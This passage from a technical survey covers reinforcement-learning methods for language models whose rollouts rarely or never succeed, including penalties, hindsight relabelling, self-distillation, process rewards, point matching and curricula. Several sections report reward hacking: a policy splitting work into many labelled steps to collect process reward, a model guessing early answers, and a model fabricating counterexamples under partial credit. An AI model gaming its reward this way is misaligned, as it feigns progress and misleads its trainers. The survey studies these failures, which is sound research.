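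Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of eight. Compared with GRPO, NAPO raised pass@256 from 70.0% to 80.0% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gains amount to three more problems solved on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.9% on AIME 2024 but fell from 13.5% to 12.2% on AIME 2025.

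The differences were larger when NAPO was compared with uniform penalties. One control gave every rollout in an all-fail group an advantage of −0.1. NAPO beat it on AIME 2024 by 27.3 points at pass@8 and 17.5 points at pass@256. NAPO led plain GRPO, which ignores all-fail groups, by only 4.5 points at pass@8, so the uniform penalty seems to have been much worse than ignoring the failures. With a uniform advantage of −1, the gap at pass@256 on AIME 2024 grew to 30 points.

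These controls show that constant penalties do not reproduce NAPO's results, but they do not test whether the ranking by early uncertainty matters. Randomly reassigning the same unequal penalties among the failures would test that. Zhu and colleagues also note that they repeated the evaluation four times on fixed checkpoints but did not repeat the training, so the results do not measure variation between training seeds. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the same settings, NAPO raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 33.3% to 37.8% but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 13.3%.

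LENS and NAPO also differ in which failures they penalize most. LENS penalizes confident failures, while NAPO penalizes those with an uncertain opening. They measure confidence differently, so the two are not exact opposites, but the conflict is a reason to doubt that either theory explains the gains.

### Penalties, replay and reallocation compared

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* compares the shifted baseline with two other ways to handle groups that yield no advantage, replay and downsampling. All four runs trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 200 updates of about 256 rollouts each. Replay stores one verified success per prompt and, when a whole group fails, substitutes it for one of the failures. Downsampling cuts rollouts from eight to two on prompts that the model fully solved at the previous visit, and gives the saved rollouts to other prompts. The accuracies below come from 177 validation problems, each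 in two formats.

| Method | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final entropy | Final output length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% | 48.0% | 0.044 | 2,729 |
| Downsampling | 49.2% | 48.9% | 0.057 | 2,129 |
| Replay | 49.7% | 42.7% | 0.058 | 3,118 |
| Shifted baseline | 47.2% | 44.4% | 0.132 | 6,247 |

None of the three methods beat GRPO's best accuracy. The differences in peak accuracy are too small to rank the methods, because the same starting weights scored anywhere from 33.9% to 40.1% in the four runs. The changes during training are clearer. The shifted baseline was slightly ahead of GRPO between updates 41 and 100, but then its entropy tripled and its outputs more than doubled in length. According to the report, this happened because the penalty never faded and the loss divided each rollout's penalty by its length, so long failures were penalized less per token.

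Replay taught the model to solve hard training prompts. On a preselected set of them, the model's own success rate in the last quarter of training was 37.8%, against 4.4% under GRPO. But validation accuracy fell by seven points over the last 50 updates, which suggests that the model had learned those particular problems and little that carried over to others. Replay also needs a stored success, so it cannot help with a prompt that nobody has solved. All four runs graded failures by severity, so some all-fail groups already had non-zero advantages, which made the conditions somewhat favourable for GRPO.

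### Wider exploration

A developer can encourage more varied outputs in general instead of penalising particular failures. Qu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Ordinary training eventually produced some reward on about 6% of these problems.

An entropy bonus is a term in the objective that rewards spreading probability more evenly over the next token. With this bonus and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share of problems with no success in eight tries stayed close to that of ordinary training. Entropy rose sharply early in the run and never came back down. The bonus rewards uncertainty at every token, even where a different choice could not lead to a solution.

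Looser clipping lets one update increase a token's probability further, so a rare success has more influence. It solved no more problems than the entropy bonus, and entropy again grew out of control. Qu and colleagues explain that one or a few gradient steps cannot make the whole successful output likely. These steps mostly boost some of its unlikely tokens, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe" that change the direction of the reasoning, and weaken the model's confidence in its usual choices. Looser clipping has no effect in an all-fail group because there is no positive advantage to clip.

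The third approach trains directly for pass@k, so that a set of k rollouts earns the reward if any of them succeeds. This should favour variety, because k copies of one answer are worth no more than a single copy. But Qu and colleagues found that raising k consistently reduced both the number of hard problems solved and the average reward. The gradient explains why:

∇pass@k = k · (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

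For k = 8, the factor multiplying ∇p is 0.06 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 7.9 at 0.001, so the objective shifts weight from easy problems to hard ones. However, ∇p is proportional to p, and a gradient that is practically zero stays practically zero when multiplied by at most k. If every rollout in a sampled group fails, every set of k rollouts also scores zero.

When a group does contain a success, the objective weakens the signal from it. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct and each rollout receives the average reward of all the sets of four that include it. The correct rollout receives 1, but each wrong one receives 3/7, because the correct rollout is in 3/7 of its sets. The gap between right and wrong shrinks from 1 to 0.57, even though a rare success should count for more.

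The shifted baseline has the same limitation. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* shows that, for 0/1 rewards and a fixed group size G, subtracting c in groups where every attempt fails adds c · ∇pass@G to the expected update. Both methods therefore depend on a pass rate that is low but not negligible. To address this, Qu and colleagues give the model the opening of a human solution, which raises the pass rate.

### Treating a failure as success at another goal

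A rollout that misses its goal has usually reached some other result, and hindsight relabelling trains on it as a successful attempt at that result. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a method for agents that receive an explicit goal. The method in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) works out what result each failed rollout reached and rewrites the prompt to ask for that result. It then trains on the rewritten prompts, paired with their rollouts, together with the original successes.

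Suppose a prompt asks for an expression that makes 50 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the model writes (3 + 5) × 7, which is 56. The rollout fails, but it is a correct answer to the same prompt with 56 as the target. The model can learn from that altered prompt and its answer how to combine numbers into a given target, and may later find (7 + 3) × 5.

This works because the target is part of the prompt, and the developer can change it freely. The earlier AIME problem can't be changed in this way. A rollout that answers 118 because it counted the origin twice has not solved a slightly different problem, and there is no obvious number to change in the question that would make its reasoning correct.

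For agents, the new goal is a sentence, so something has to write it. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a rewritten goal only if the agent's recorded observations support every factual claim in it and two language models independently judge, with sufficient confidence, that the run achieved it. A failed search for a cheap flight on Friday might become a successful search for flights on Friday. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A model that interprets video describes what the robot did, and this description replaces the instruction. A separate query then checks whether the robot completed the new instruction. If the answer is "unsure", the run receives little or no reward.

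Relabelled rollouts are also off-policy, since the model produced them in response to a different prompt. It might rarely write the same output for the new prompt, so the update must correct for the difference in probability. The new goals are biased towards what the model already does. A web agent that always stops at the search page would collect many successes at reaching search pages and none at completing a purchase. Relabelling is therefore most useful when the goals lie on a continuum, so that learning to reach nearby goals helps the model reach the original one.

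### Textual feedback and a second try

The methods above that keep the original goal use only the fact that the outputs failed. Written feedback can also give the reason. In Singh and colleagues' method, Bi-NAC, an actor model writes a first attempt, a critic model comments on it, and the actor writes a second attempt with the comment in its prompt. The verifier scores the second attempt, and that score is the training reward for both attempts and the comment. A wrong first attempt can therefore become more likely if it leads to a successful second attempt.

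Training the critic matters more than having one. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a small Llama model scored 26.2% before training and 36.6% after GRPO. Adding a fixed critic raised the score to 39.6%, and training the critic together with the actor raised it to 46.6%. The comparison with GRPO is not quite even, since Bi-NAC uses a second model and a second attempt at test time. However, when Singh and colleagues compared systems by total size, their pair of models, with 2 billion parameters in total, still beat a 3-billion-parameter GRPO model, which scored 41.4%.

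A developer can train the model to produce the improved answer on its first attempt, so that it doesn't need feedback at test time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) does this by sampling second attempts with the critique in the prompt, then training the model to write them from the original prompt alone. This still requires some second attempts to be better than the first.

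### Self-distillation from feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, remove the second attempt as well. Their method, SDPO, uses the same model in two roles. As the student, it writes an attempt y from the prompt x. As the teacher, it sees the prompt and the feedback f, such as an error message, and recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt. The advantage of a candidate token v at position t is

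A_t(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ],

where y_<t is the attempt up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, its advantage is −1.8. If it raises another's from 0.05 to 0.4, that token's advantage is +2.1, even though the student did not choose it. Unlike a penalty on the whole output, this indicates where the mistake is and what to write there instead.

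In one example, the model has to write a Python function that returns the numbers up to n, and it writes range(1, n + 1). The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities then drop at the mistake and hardly change elsewhere. This calculation doesn't use the group's mean reward, so a group in which every attempt failed can still produce a full set of non-zero advantages.

On competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the final accuracy of Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts. Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single questions so hard that pass@64 was below 3%, or a pass rate under about 0.05% per attempt. SDPO found a first solution with a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed. This is strong evidence that a model can learn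 from failures alone, whereas GRPO cannot begin to learn on such a question until an attempt succeeds.

The content of the feedback makes a large difference. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher a critique that followed the model's own solution step by step. This beat GRPO by 16.1 points and a teacher that saw a reference solution by 5.3 points. A reference solution usually differs in both approach and wording, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps, while the step-by-step critique mainly changes the tokens where the reasoning fails.

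Raw error messages can also give the teacher too little information. By default, SDPO shows the teacher a successful rollout from the same group if there is one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found that SDPO depends heavily on these examples. When they sampled only one rollout per prompt, which rules out such examples, its accuracy at tagging financial terms dropped substantially. Their method, RESD, first has the model explain in writing what caused each failure and how to avoid it. It also collects lessons from many failures in a list, called the playbook, and removes entries that do more harm than good. The teacher sees both the explanation and the playbook.

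The largest gain was in writing programs in an unfamiliar miniature language, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking almost never succeeded at first. Average accuracy was 0.6% with a variant of SDPO and 35.8% with RESD, each using one rollout per prompt. The task suits RESD because the test results are detailed and the same few rules of the language cause many of the failures, so a lesson from one problem helps with the next. A maths problem whose checker returns only "wrong" has neither advantage, and any explanation of the failure would have to come from the model that could not solve it.

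## Rewarding partial progress

An outcome reward gives the AIME rollout that ends at 118 the same score as a page of gibberish. Scoring the parts of an output would separate the two, so a group in which every rollout fails could still produce non-zero advantages. HERO already ranks failed rollouts by a reward model's overall score, but a developer can also give credit for parts that are easier to check. The policy may learn to collect this credit without getting closer to solving the task.

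### Tests, distances and milestones

For programming tasks, the simplest partial score is the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the result, so a program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7 instead of 0. This score doesn't distinguish between failed programs if all ten tests depend on the same missing function, because every failed program still scores zero. A program can also pass tests without solving the task, for example by always returning an empty list when that is the right answer to three of them.

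When the target is a known text, the reward can use edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target. Clay and colleagues tried this on their film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the quotation in 10% of samples after training on the outcome reward, and in nearly 50% after training on edit distance. However, when they first fine-tuned the model on the quotation, the outcome reward led to more exact copies than edit distance did. Under edit distance, a copy with one wrong letter loses very little reward because it is only one edit from the 68-character target.

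For the AIME problem, they had a language model check each rollout for five milestones from the known solution, with rewards that grew exponentially from one milestone to the next. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of samples before training, 10.2% after training on the outcome reward and 92.2% after training on the milestones. Some of its solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference. This large effect comes from a single problem, with a judge built for it. However, when the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, the average milestone reward still rose to about 0.6, but the model never solved the problem.

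### Process reward models and the first error

A process reward model is a learned function that scores each step of a solution, so nobody has to write milestones for every problem. Its scores can measure different things, such as whether a step is correct or whether it is useful. A model that scores correctness will reward a true statement even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tested a method that mixes the average step score with the outcome reward. It scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than plain GRPO over eight mathematics benchmarks on all three of their Qwen3 models. They argue that raw step scores are biased and hard to interpret, whereas the location of the first mistake has a definite right answer.

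VPPO uses the process reward model only to find the first error in a failed rollout, which it takes to be the first step that scores below 0.8. Tokens before that step receive a reward of 0.5 and the rest receive 0, and VPPO then subtracts the group's average. If every rollout in a group fails and the rewarded part makes up 30% of each, the average is 0.15. The early tokens then get an advantage of +0.35 and the later ones get −0.15, whereas GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero.

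Of 3,000 failed rollouts that Liu and colleagues examined, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average these steps made up 34% of the solution. On 1,700 failed solutions with human labels, the detector found the exact step where the first error occurred in 63% of cases, stopped too early in 25% and too late in 7%, and found no error in the rest. Stopping too late does the most harm, because it rewards a mistake.

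The policy also learned to exploit the method's reliance on "Step 1", "Step 2" labels to recognise steps. It split its work into many small steps, which moved more of its text ahead of the first error. Liu and colleagues countered this by giving no reward to the last stretch of text before the error, a stretch as long as the prompt. With this change, VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. They trained on ordinary MATH problems, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from all-fail groups.

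### Step values from fresh rollouts

Another way to score a step is to measure whether it makes success more likely. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this without a learned scorer. It pauses a rollout at the end of a step, samples K fresh continuations from the current policy and uses the share that succeed as an estimate of the value V at that point. The advantage of a step is

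A = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

If one of eight continuations sampled from just before a step succeeds, and five of eight sampled from just after it succeed, the step's advantage is 0.5. Comparing success rates this way can identify the decisive step in a long solution, even if the rollout that contained it later failed.

On a very hard problem, however, all the continuations usually fail. The estimates of V before and after the step are then both zero, so the advantage is zero too. Suppose the method samples eight continuations at each of ten points in a rollout, and each continuation has a 0.1% chance of success. There is a 92% chance that all 80 fail. Starting partway through a rollout doesn't raise the average success rate, because the continuations' success rate, averaged over all the partial outputs the policy writes, equals the original pass rate p. A success therefore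 still takes about 1/p continuations, although each one is shorter than a full rollout.

Choosing the starting points well can raise the success rate. Liu and colleagues found that the model failed all 32 attempts on eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, but solved each of the eight at least once when it restarted from just before the first error in a failed attempt. The comparison favours the restarts because they gave the model more tries, with up to 32 starting points per problem and 32 continuations from each.

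Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure the change in success rate under a different policy, called the prover, and train a model to predict it. A prover that can finish problems the policy can't may give non-zero values where VinePPO gives zero. One option is a prover that makes K attempts with the policy and keeps the best. If the policy's success rate is V, this prover's is 1 − (1 − V)^K, which is higher than V when V is between 0 and 1 and K is greater than 1, but still zero when V is zero. In a graph-search test described in the next section, dense-reward methods failed when the starting model never succeeded.

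### Potential-based shaping

Any reward for intermediate steps can change which policy is best. An agent that earns a point each time it passes a checkpoint may do better by circling the checkpoint than by finishing. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without this side effect. The developer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising each state s is, and adds

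F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and γ is usually 1.

With γ = 1, the added rewards along an output sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero at every end state, this sum is −Φ(start), which is the same for every output to a given prompt. The added rewards therefore don't change the ranking of policies. The agent that circles a checkpoint gains no extra reward from each loop, because leaving the checkpoint subtracts the same amount that arriving added.

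The same cancellation limits how much shaping can help all-fail groups. A rollout that reaches three milestones and then fails gains 3 for the milestones and loses 3 at the end. Its total is 0, like that of every other failure, so GRPO's advantages are still zero. A developer could instead weight each token by the sum of the rewards that follow it. That sum is the final reward minus Φ at the token's position, so the potential acts as a baseline and the expected gradient is still p · μ. Shaping can reduce noise and help algorithms that learn from short stretches of an output, but it does not increase the expected gradient in this kind of training.

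### Progressive point matching

Progressive point matching, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, keeps the credit when a rollout fails. It needs one reference solution per problem and works as follows:

1. A language model extracts a list of intermediate results, called reasoning points, from the reference solution. The last point is the final answer.
2. A language model also records which points depend on which others.
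3. The policy writes a rollout, and the method splits it into segments, such as turns or chunks of equal length.
4. After each segment, a judge reads everything written so far and counts the points reached. This count is φ.
5. Each segment earns the increase in φ that it caused.

A point the rollout never stated also counts as reached if the rollout has reached every point that depends on it. Every point leads to the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the answer gets credit for every point, whatever route it took.

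The AIME problem, for example, can be divided into four points: (1) the factorisation, (2) the 51 solutions on the first line, (3) the 67 on the second and (4) the answer, 117. Points 2 and 3 depend on point 1, and point 4 depends on points 2 and 3.

| Rollout, in four segments | φ after each segment | Segment rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, counts 51, counts 67, answers 118 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
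| Factors, counts 51, miscounts 66, answers 116 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Factors wrongly and never recovers | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Solves for x, sorts the solutions by y, adds 1 + 32 + 34 + 50 = 117 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 |

The first three rollouts all fail but now have different scores. The last rollout states none of the intermediate results in the list, so without the rule for other routes it would earn 1 point, less than the rollout that answered 118. Its first three segments still earn nothing, although they contain the work. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem in their usual setup by adding the outcome reward to every segment.

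They prove that the best policies under this reward are the same as under the outcome reward, provided that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. This follows because the segment rewards add up to the final value of φ, which can equal the number of points only if the rollout reached the goal. A policy therefore earns the maximum average reward only if it always succeeds.

The condition matters when success is uncertain. If a problem has four points, a policy that solves it 30% of the time and otherwise reaches none of them averages 1.2 points, while a policy that always reaches three points but never solves the problem averages 3. The two rewards would rank these policies in opposite orders. The practical version also seems to depart from the proof. The prompt for step 2 includes an instruction not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant. If the language model follows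 it, a correct answer reached by another route may earn less than full credit.

### How much faster the theory predicts learning to be

Fu and colleagues compare the rewards by the signal-to-noise ratio of one policy update. In their model, the task has n points and the policy attempts one per turn. An attempt succeeds with probability q if the policy has already reached the points that this one depends on. The probability q is the same for every point and stays fixed as the task grows. Turns succeed or fail independently, and the reward detects every point correctly.

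For the outcome reward, the ratio then scales as q^(n/2), which is the square root of the pass rate q^n, as earlier. If all tokens share credit for the number of points reached, the ratio scales as n^(−1/2), as long as the points are not too strongly correlated. At q = 0.9, going from 50 to 100 points multiplies the number of rollouts needed for a given ratio by about 190 with the outcome reward, but only by 2 with shared partial credit.

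Crediting each turn only with its own point does even better in most cases. The ratio grows as √n when the points are independent and stays constant when each depends on the one before. In less regular tasks it can fall as 1/log n, or as n^(−1/2) in the worst case.

These results describe a single update, and a strong signal may concern only the beginning of the task. In a chain with q = 0.5, the policy reaches one point on average no matter how long the chain is, so almost all the signal concerns the first few points. The policy starts to reach later points regularly only as training improves its success on the earlier ones. Crediting each turn with only its own point also ignores that early points make later ones possible. The expected update therefore differs from the gradient of the total score, and the proof about optimal policies does not directly cover this update.

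Liu and colleagues bound the total number of samples instead. They model a hard problem as a tree with H layers, in which each node is a reasoning step and correct paths are rare. Under a standard policy optimisation algorithm, learning a near-optimal policy takes at least about 2^H / H samples on average with the outcome reward, and at most about H with a reward for the steps before the first error, ignoring constants and logarithms. As H rises from 20 to 40, the first bound grows from about 52,000 to about 27 billion, while the second only doubles. The policy has to find a complete correct path by luck when it gets only the outcome reward, whereas the location of the first error lets it learn one layer at a time.

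A factor of two per layer corresponds to a 50% chance of getting each step right, and a pretrained model usually does much better. The real gap should therefore grow more slowly with length, though still exponentially if accuracy per step stays the same. In practice, the reward also depends on a detector that correctly identifies the exact step less than two thirds of the time.

### Results on problems with almost no successes

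Fu and colleagues tested point matching on synthetic maths problems of three lengths with Qwen3-1.7B, giving each method the same number of training tokens.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge's verdict on whether each segment is correct | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, one score per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
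| Point matching, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Point matching per segment did no better than the outcome reward on the shortest problems, but it was much better at length 16 and about twice as accurate at length 24. Rewarding correct segments did no better than the outcome reward at any length, probably because a correct segment need not bring the solution closer. At length 24, the accuracy of point matching fell from 19.1% to 6.3% without the added outcome reward, and to 7.1% when Fu and colleagues divided by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does. Both are below the 9.1% for the outcome reward alone.

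A harder test used the 382 competition problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a limit of 4,000 tokens and evaluated it with a limit of 16,000.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Judge's verdict on whether each segment is correct | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
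| Point matching without credit for other routes | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

GRPO did not improve the model, as the theory predicts, while point matching raised pass@1 about ninefold. With point matching, about 95% of rollouts contributed to training, compared with about 0.2% under the outcome reward. This is good evidence that partial credit can get learning started when successes are absent, although the model still fails more than 96% of the time.

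Parts of the experimental setup favour point matching or limit what the result shows. The researchers kept only problems that the model could sometimes solve when given the first ten paragraphs of a solution, which excluded the hardest ones. POPE trains the model to continue from the opening of a solution, but here that opening was only one paragraph, which may have been too little. The evaluation seems to use the training problems, so the table does not show transfer to new ones. The reference solutions came from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the method adds information the policy did not have.

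Raising the length limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens unexpectedly lowered pass@8 slightly, to 12.5%. Fu and colleagues found that with the longer limit, the model learned to guess an answer early and stop. At 4,000 tokens it could not finish, so it earned reward only for intermediate results, and guessing brought none. The credit for other routes also made little difference at 8,000 tokens.

The advantage mostly disappears on less extreme problems. In a separate experiment, the base model solved 15.6% of the training problems. After training, point matching scored 45.9% on held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for GRPO, but on AIME 2025 it scored 53.5% and GRPO scored 56.0%.

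### Credit for wrong answers that look plausible

Partial credit can also change what the model does when it should not answer. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements, which they made by removing one hypothesis from a true theorem. Removing "of prime order" from "every finite group of prime order is abelian", for example, leaves the false claim that every finite group is abelian. The model has to give a witness, an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion. A program checks each condition separately, which makes partial credit easy to compute:

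r = 0.25 · (share of hypotheses satisfied) + 0.65 · (1 if the conclusion fails) + 0.10 · (1 if the format is right),

minus 0.30 for answering that no counterexample exists and minus 1 for a witness that the program cannot read.

A non-abelian group, such as the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle, earns the full 1.00. The cyclic group of order four is finite but abelian, so it is not a counterexample, but it still earns 0.35. Abstaining in the right format earns −0.20. The sparse alternative gives 1 if the conclusion fails and 0 for a readable wrong witness or an abstention.

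Across four training runs with each reward, the model disproved 49% of new false statements with the dense reward and 46% with the sparse one, a difference within noise. The researchers then gave it true theorems in the same format, where the correct response is to abstain. It recognised 33% of them after dense training and 66% after sparse training. The two rewards therefore led to different behaviour despite similar success rates on false statements, and the densely trained model often made up counterexamples to true theorems.

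Zouak and colleagues attribute this to the partial credit for satisfied hypotheses. But their dense reward also penalises abstention, and that penalty alone makes a well-formatted wrong witness (0.10) better than abstaining (−0.20). A run with the penalty but without the partial credit would separate the two causes. The gap also nearly vanished (71% and 75%) when the researchers asked directly whether a theorem was true. The untrained model already disproved 30% of the statements, so sparse reward was not much of an obstacle here and partial credit could bring little benefit.

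### Higher scores without the intended method

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, examined whether partial rewards teach the method they are meant to encourage. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time and repeatedly takes the next one that fits. Each problem has a single correct sequence, so a partial reward can be based on the share of the sequence that the model gets right before its first mistake.

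With this prefix reward, a majority vote over 256 samples gave the correct sequence on 71% of test problems, compared with 72% with a reward for exact sequences and 34% with a reward for only the number of chosen activities. Scoring the sequence helped a great deal, but giving partial credit for it did not improve accuracy further. The model often began its answer with a list of activities that was supposed to be sorted, but the list was exactly right in only about 2% of cases under either sequence reward. The model had apparently learned to produce good schedules without relying much on the list.

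Alam and Rastogi then rewarded only the sorting step. Accuracy on the task fell to nearly 0% because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. A policy can earn the maximum sorting reward without solving the problem, which point matching tries to prevent. The model could still recover if they switched to the answer reward after ten updates on sorting, but after 30 it no longer improved, even on the training problems. Combining the sorting reward with rewards for the answer and the sequence restored accuracy, but sorting on the test problems did not improve.

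### Judges compared with the answer key

Without a reference solution, a judge has to estimate both whether the answer is right and how far a failed attempt got. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests a judge whose scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The judge also assigns a probability to each possible location of the first error. Its progress score is the expected share of steps before that error. If a four-step solution has a 10% chance of containing no error, a 60% chance of going wrong at step 3 and a 30% chance of going wrong at step 4, the score is 0.1 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.75 = 0.625.

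The paper checks the judge's error locations with fresh rollouts. On 800 failed answers to hard problems, the policy recovered in 13.3% of tries when it restarted just before the step the judge flagged, and in 6.9% when it restarted just after. For a randomly chosen step, the two rates were about the same, so the judge finds real errors.

On the full set of MATH training problems, rewarding only the judge's estimate that the answer was correct raised Qwen3-1.7B from 72.2% to 76.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. The judge was weaker on the 1,758 problems that the model had solved in at most three of eight attempts, where rewarding its estimate plus half-weighted progress for doubtful answers gave 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. The judge had become overconfident, with an average reward probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers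 were correct. Right answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0.

Adding the progress score to the answer key, so that only failed attempts got partial credit, gave 75.7%, 0.4 points more than the answer key alone. The gain was small even though 42% to 51% of groups in that run had no correct answer, and the progress score gave all of them graded rewards. Each reward had only one run, and none of the differences between the three hard-problem runs is statistically significant. FuturixAI, which built the judge, also ran the study. It proposes recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which should correct the overconfidence but would still require some reference answers.

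## Training on easier tasks alongside or before the hard ones

Instead of giving partial credit for pieces of a hard task, a developer can keep the plain outcome reward and add easier tasks that the model sometimes solves. Training on these helps with the hard task if they share steps with it, because mastering a step raises the model's pass rate on every task that includes that step.

### The basic calculation

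Suppose a task takes six steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. The pass rate is 0.1^6, so the first success takes about a million tries on average. Now suppose the developer also has tasks that consist of only the first step, the first two steps and so on, each with its own checkable answer. The model passes the one-step task about once in ten tries. Once it has mastered that task, its pass rate on the two-step task is also about 0.1, since only the second step is still uncertain. The same holds for each longer task, so the first successes on all six tasks take about 60 tries in total, instead of a million.

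Mastering a stage takes more than one success. If each stage took 1,000 successes, the whole sequence would take up to 60,000 tries, still far fewer than direct training needs for its first success. Mastery may also be incomplete. If training brings each earlier step only to a 0.9 success rate, the six first successes take about 79 tries in total. At 0.5, they take 630, more than half of them in the last stage.

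The developer doesn't have to present the tasks in order. In a fixed, equal mixture of all six lengths, the model learns the shortest task first because the others almost never earn a reward, then the next shortest, and so on. Only one try in six goes to the length that the model is ready to learn, so the total rises to about 360 tries, which is still modest.

The calculation assumes that the short tasks contain the same steps as the long one, and that a step learned in a short task works equally well in a long one. Zhao's experiments give some reason to doubt the second assumption, since asking for more steps lowered accuracy on the first steps.

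### Proofs for reasoning trees

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) generalize this calculation in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*. If direct training needs N samples, and a curriculum has L stages that each need about N^(1/L) samples, the curriculum needs about L · N^(1/L) in total. For N = 1,000,000 and L = 6, that is about 60 samples. This is only arithmetic, and the harder part is to show that a transformer can learn each stage from that few samples.

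They prove this for a model that solves a problem by choosing one of about d items at each of k steps and then stopping. The starting model chooses uniformly, so its pass rate falls as d^−(k+1). Direct training needs at least about d^(2k+2) samples, while a curriculum that lengthens the task one step at a time needs at most about (k + 1) · d², ignoring logarithms. The exponent for direct training is twice that of the pass rate because a wrong choice can also lead to the right answer by luck. The learner therefore has to detect a tiny difference between two success rates, and the samples needed grow with the inverse square of that difference.

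In a simulation, the model had to find which three of eight bits determine whether the answer is 0 or 1. Training with the curriculum converged with 76 samples, while direct training needed 1.6 million.

The setup favours the curriculum because the curriculum takes one gradient step per stage, while the direct learner takes only one in total. The model also already knows how to combine the items and only has to learn which ones to choose, and a verifier can check every shorter version of the task. The gain was much smaller on real tasks. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, MATH and Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Average pass@1 across the three was 4.7% with ordinary GRPO and 6.4% with the lengthening curriculum, while average pass@256 was 50.1% with GRPO and 52.3% with the curriculum. Sparse reward was less of an obstacle here because the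 starting model already solved 37% of the problems within 256 tries.

### Why short examples matter in graph traversal

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and names a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting point. It can solve the task by following the links forward. A policy that moves back and forth along the correct chain also earns the full reward, but takes much longer to reach the end.

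An untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the probability of at least one such jump and S the success rate without one, the total success rate is

(1 − h) · S + h / 2.

Suppose each step has a 10% chance of a jump. A five-step walk avoids jumping 59% of the time, but a 100-step walk does so only 0.003% of the time. From a distant start, the model therefore succeeds about half the time whatever it does, and the gradient is exponentially small. The signal disappears even though the reward isn't sparse, because success depends on almost nothing the model did.

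Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about this task:

- If a share c of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps from the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε in a time proportional to at most n² / (c · ε²). It then does so from any starting point, including starts farther away than any in training.
- If every example starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's outputs remain almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

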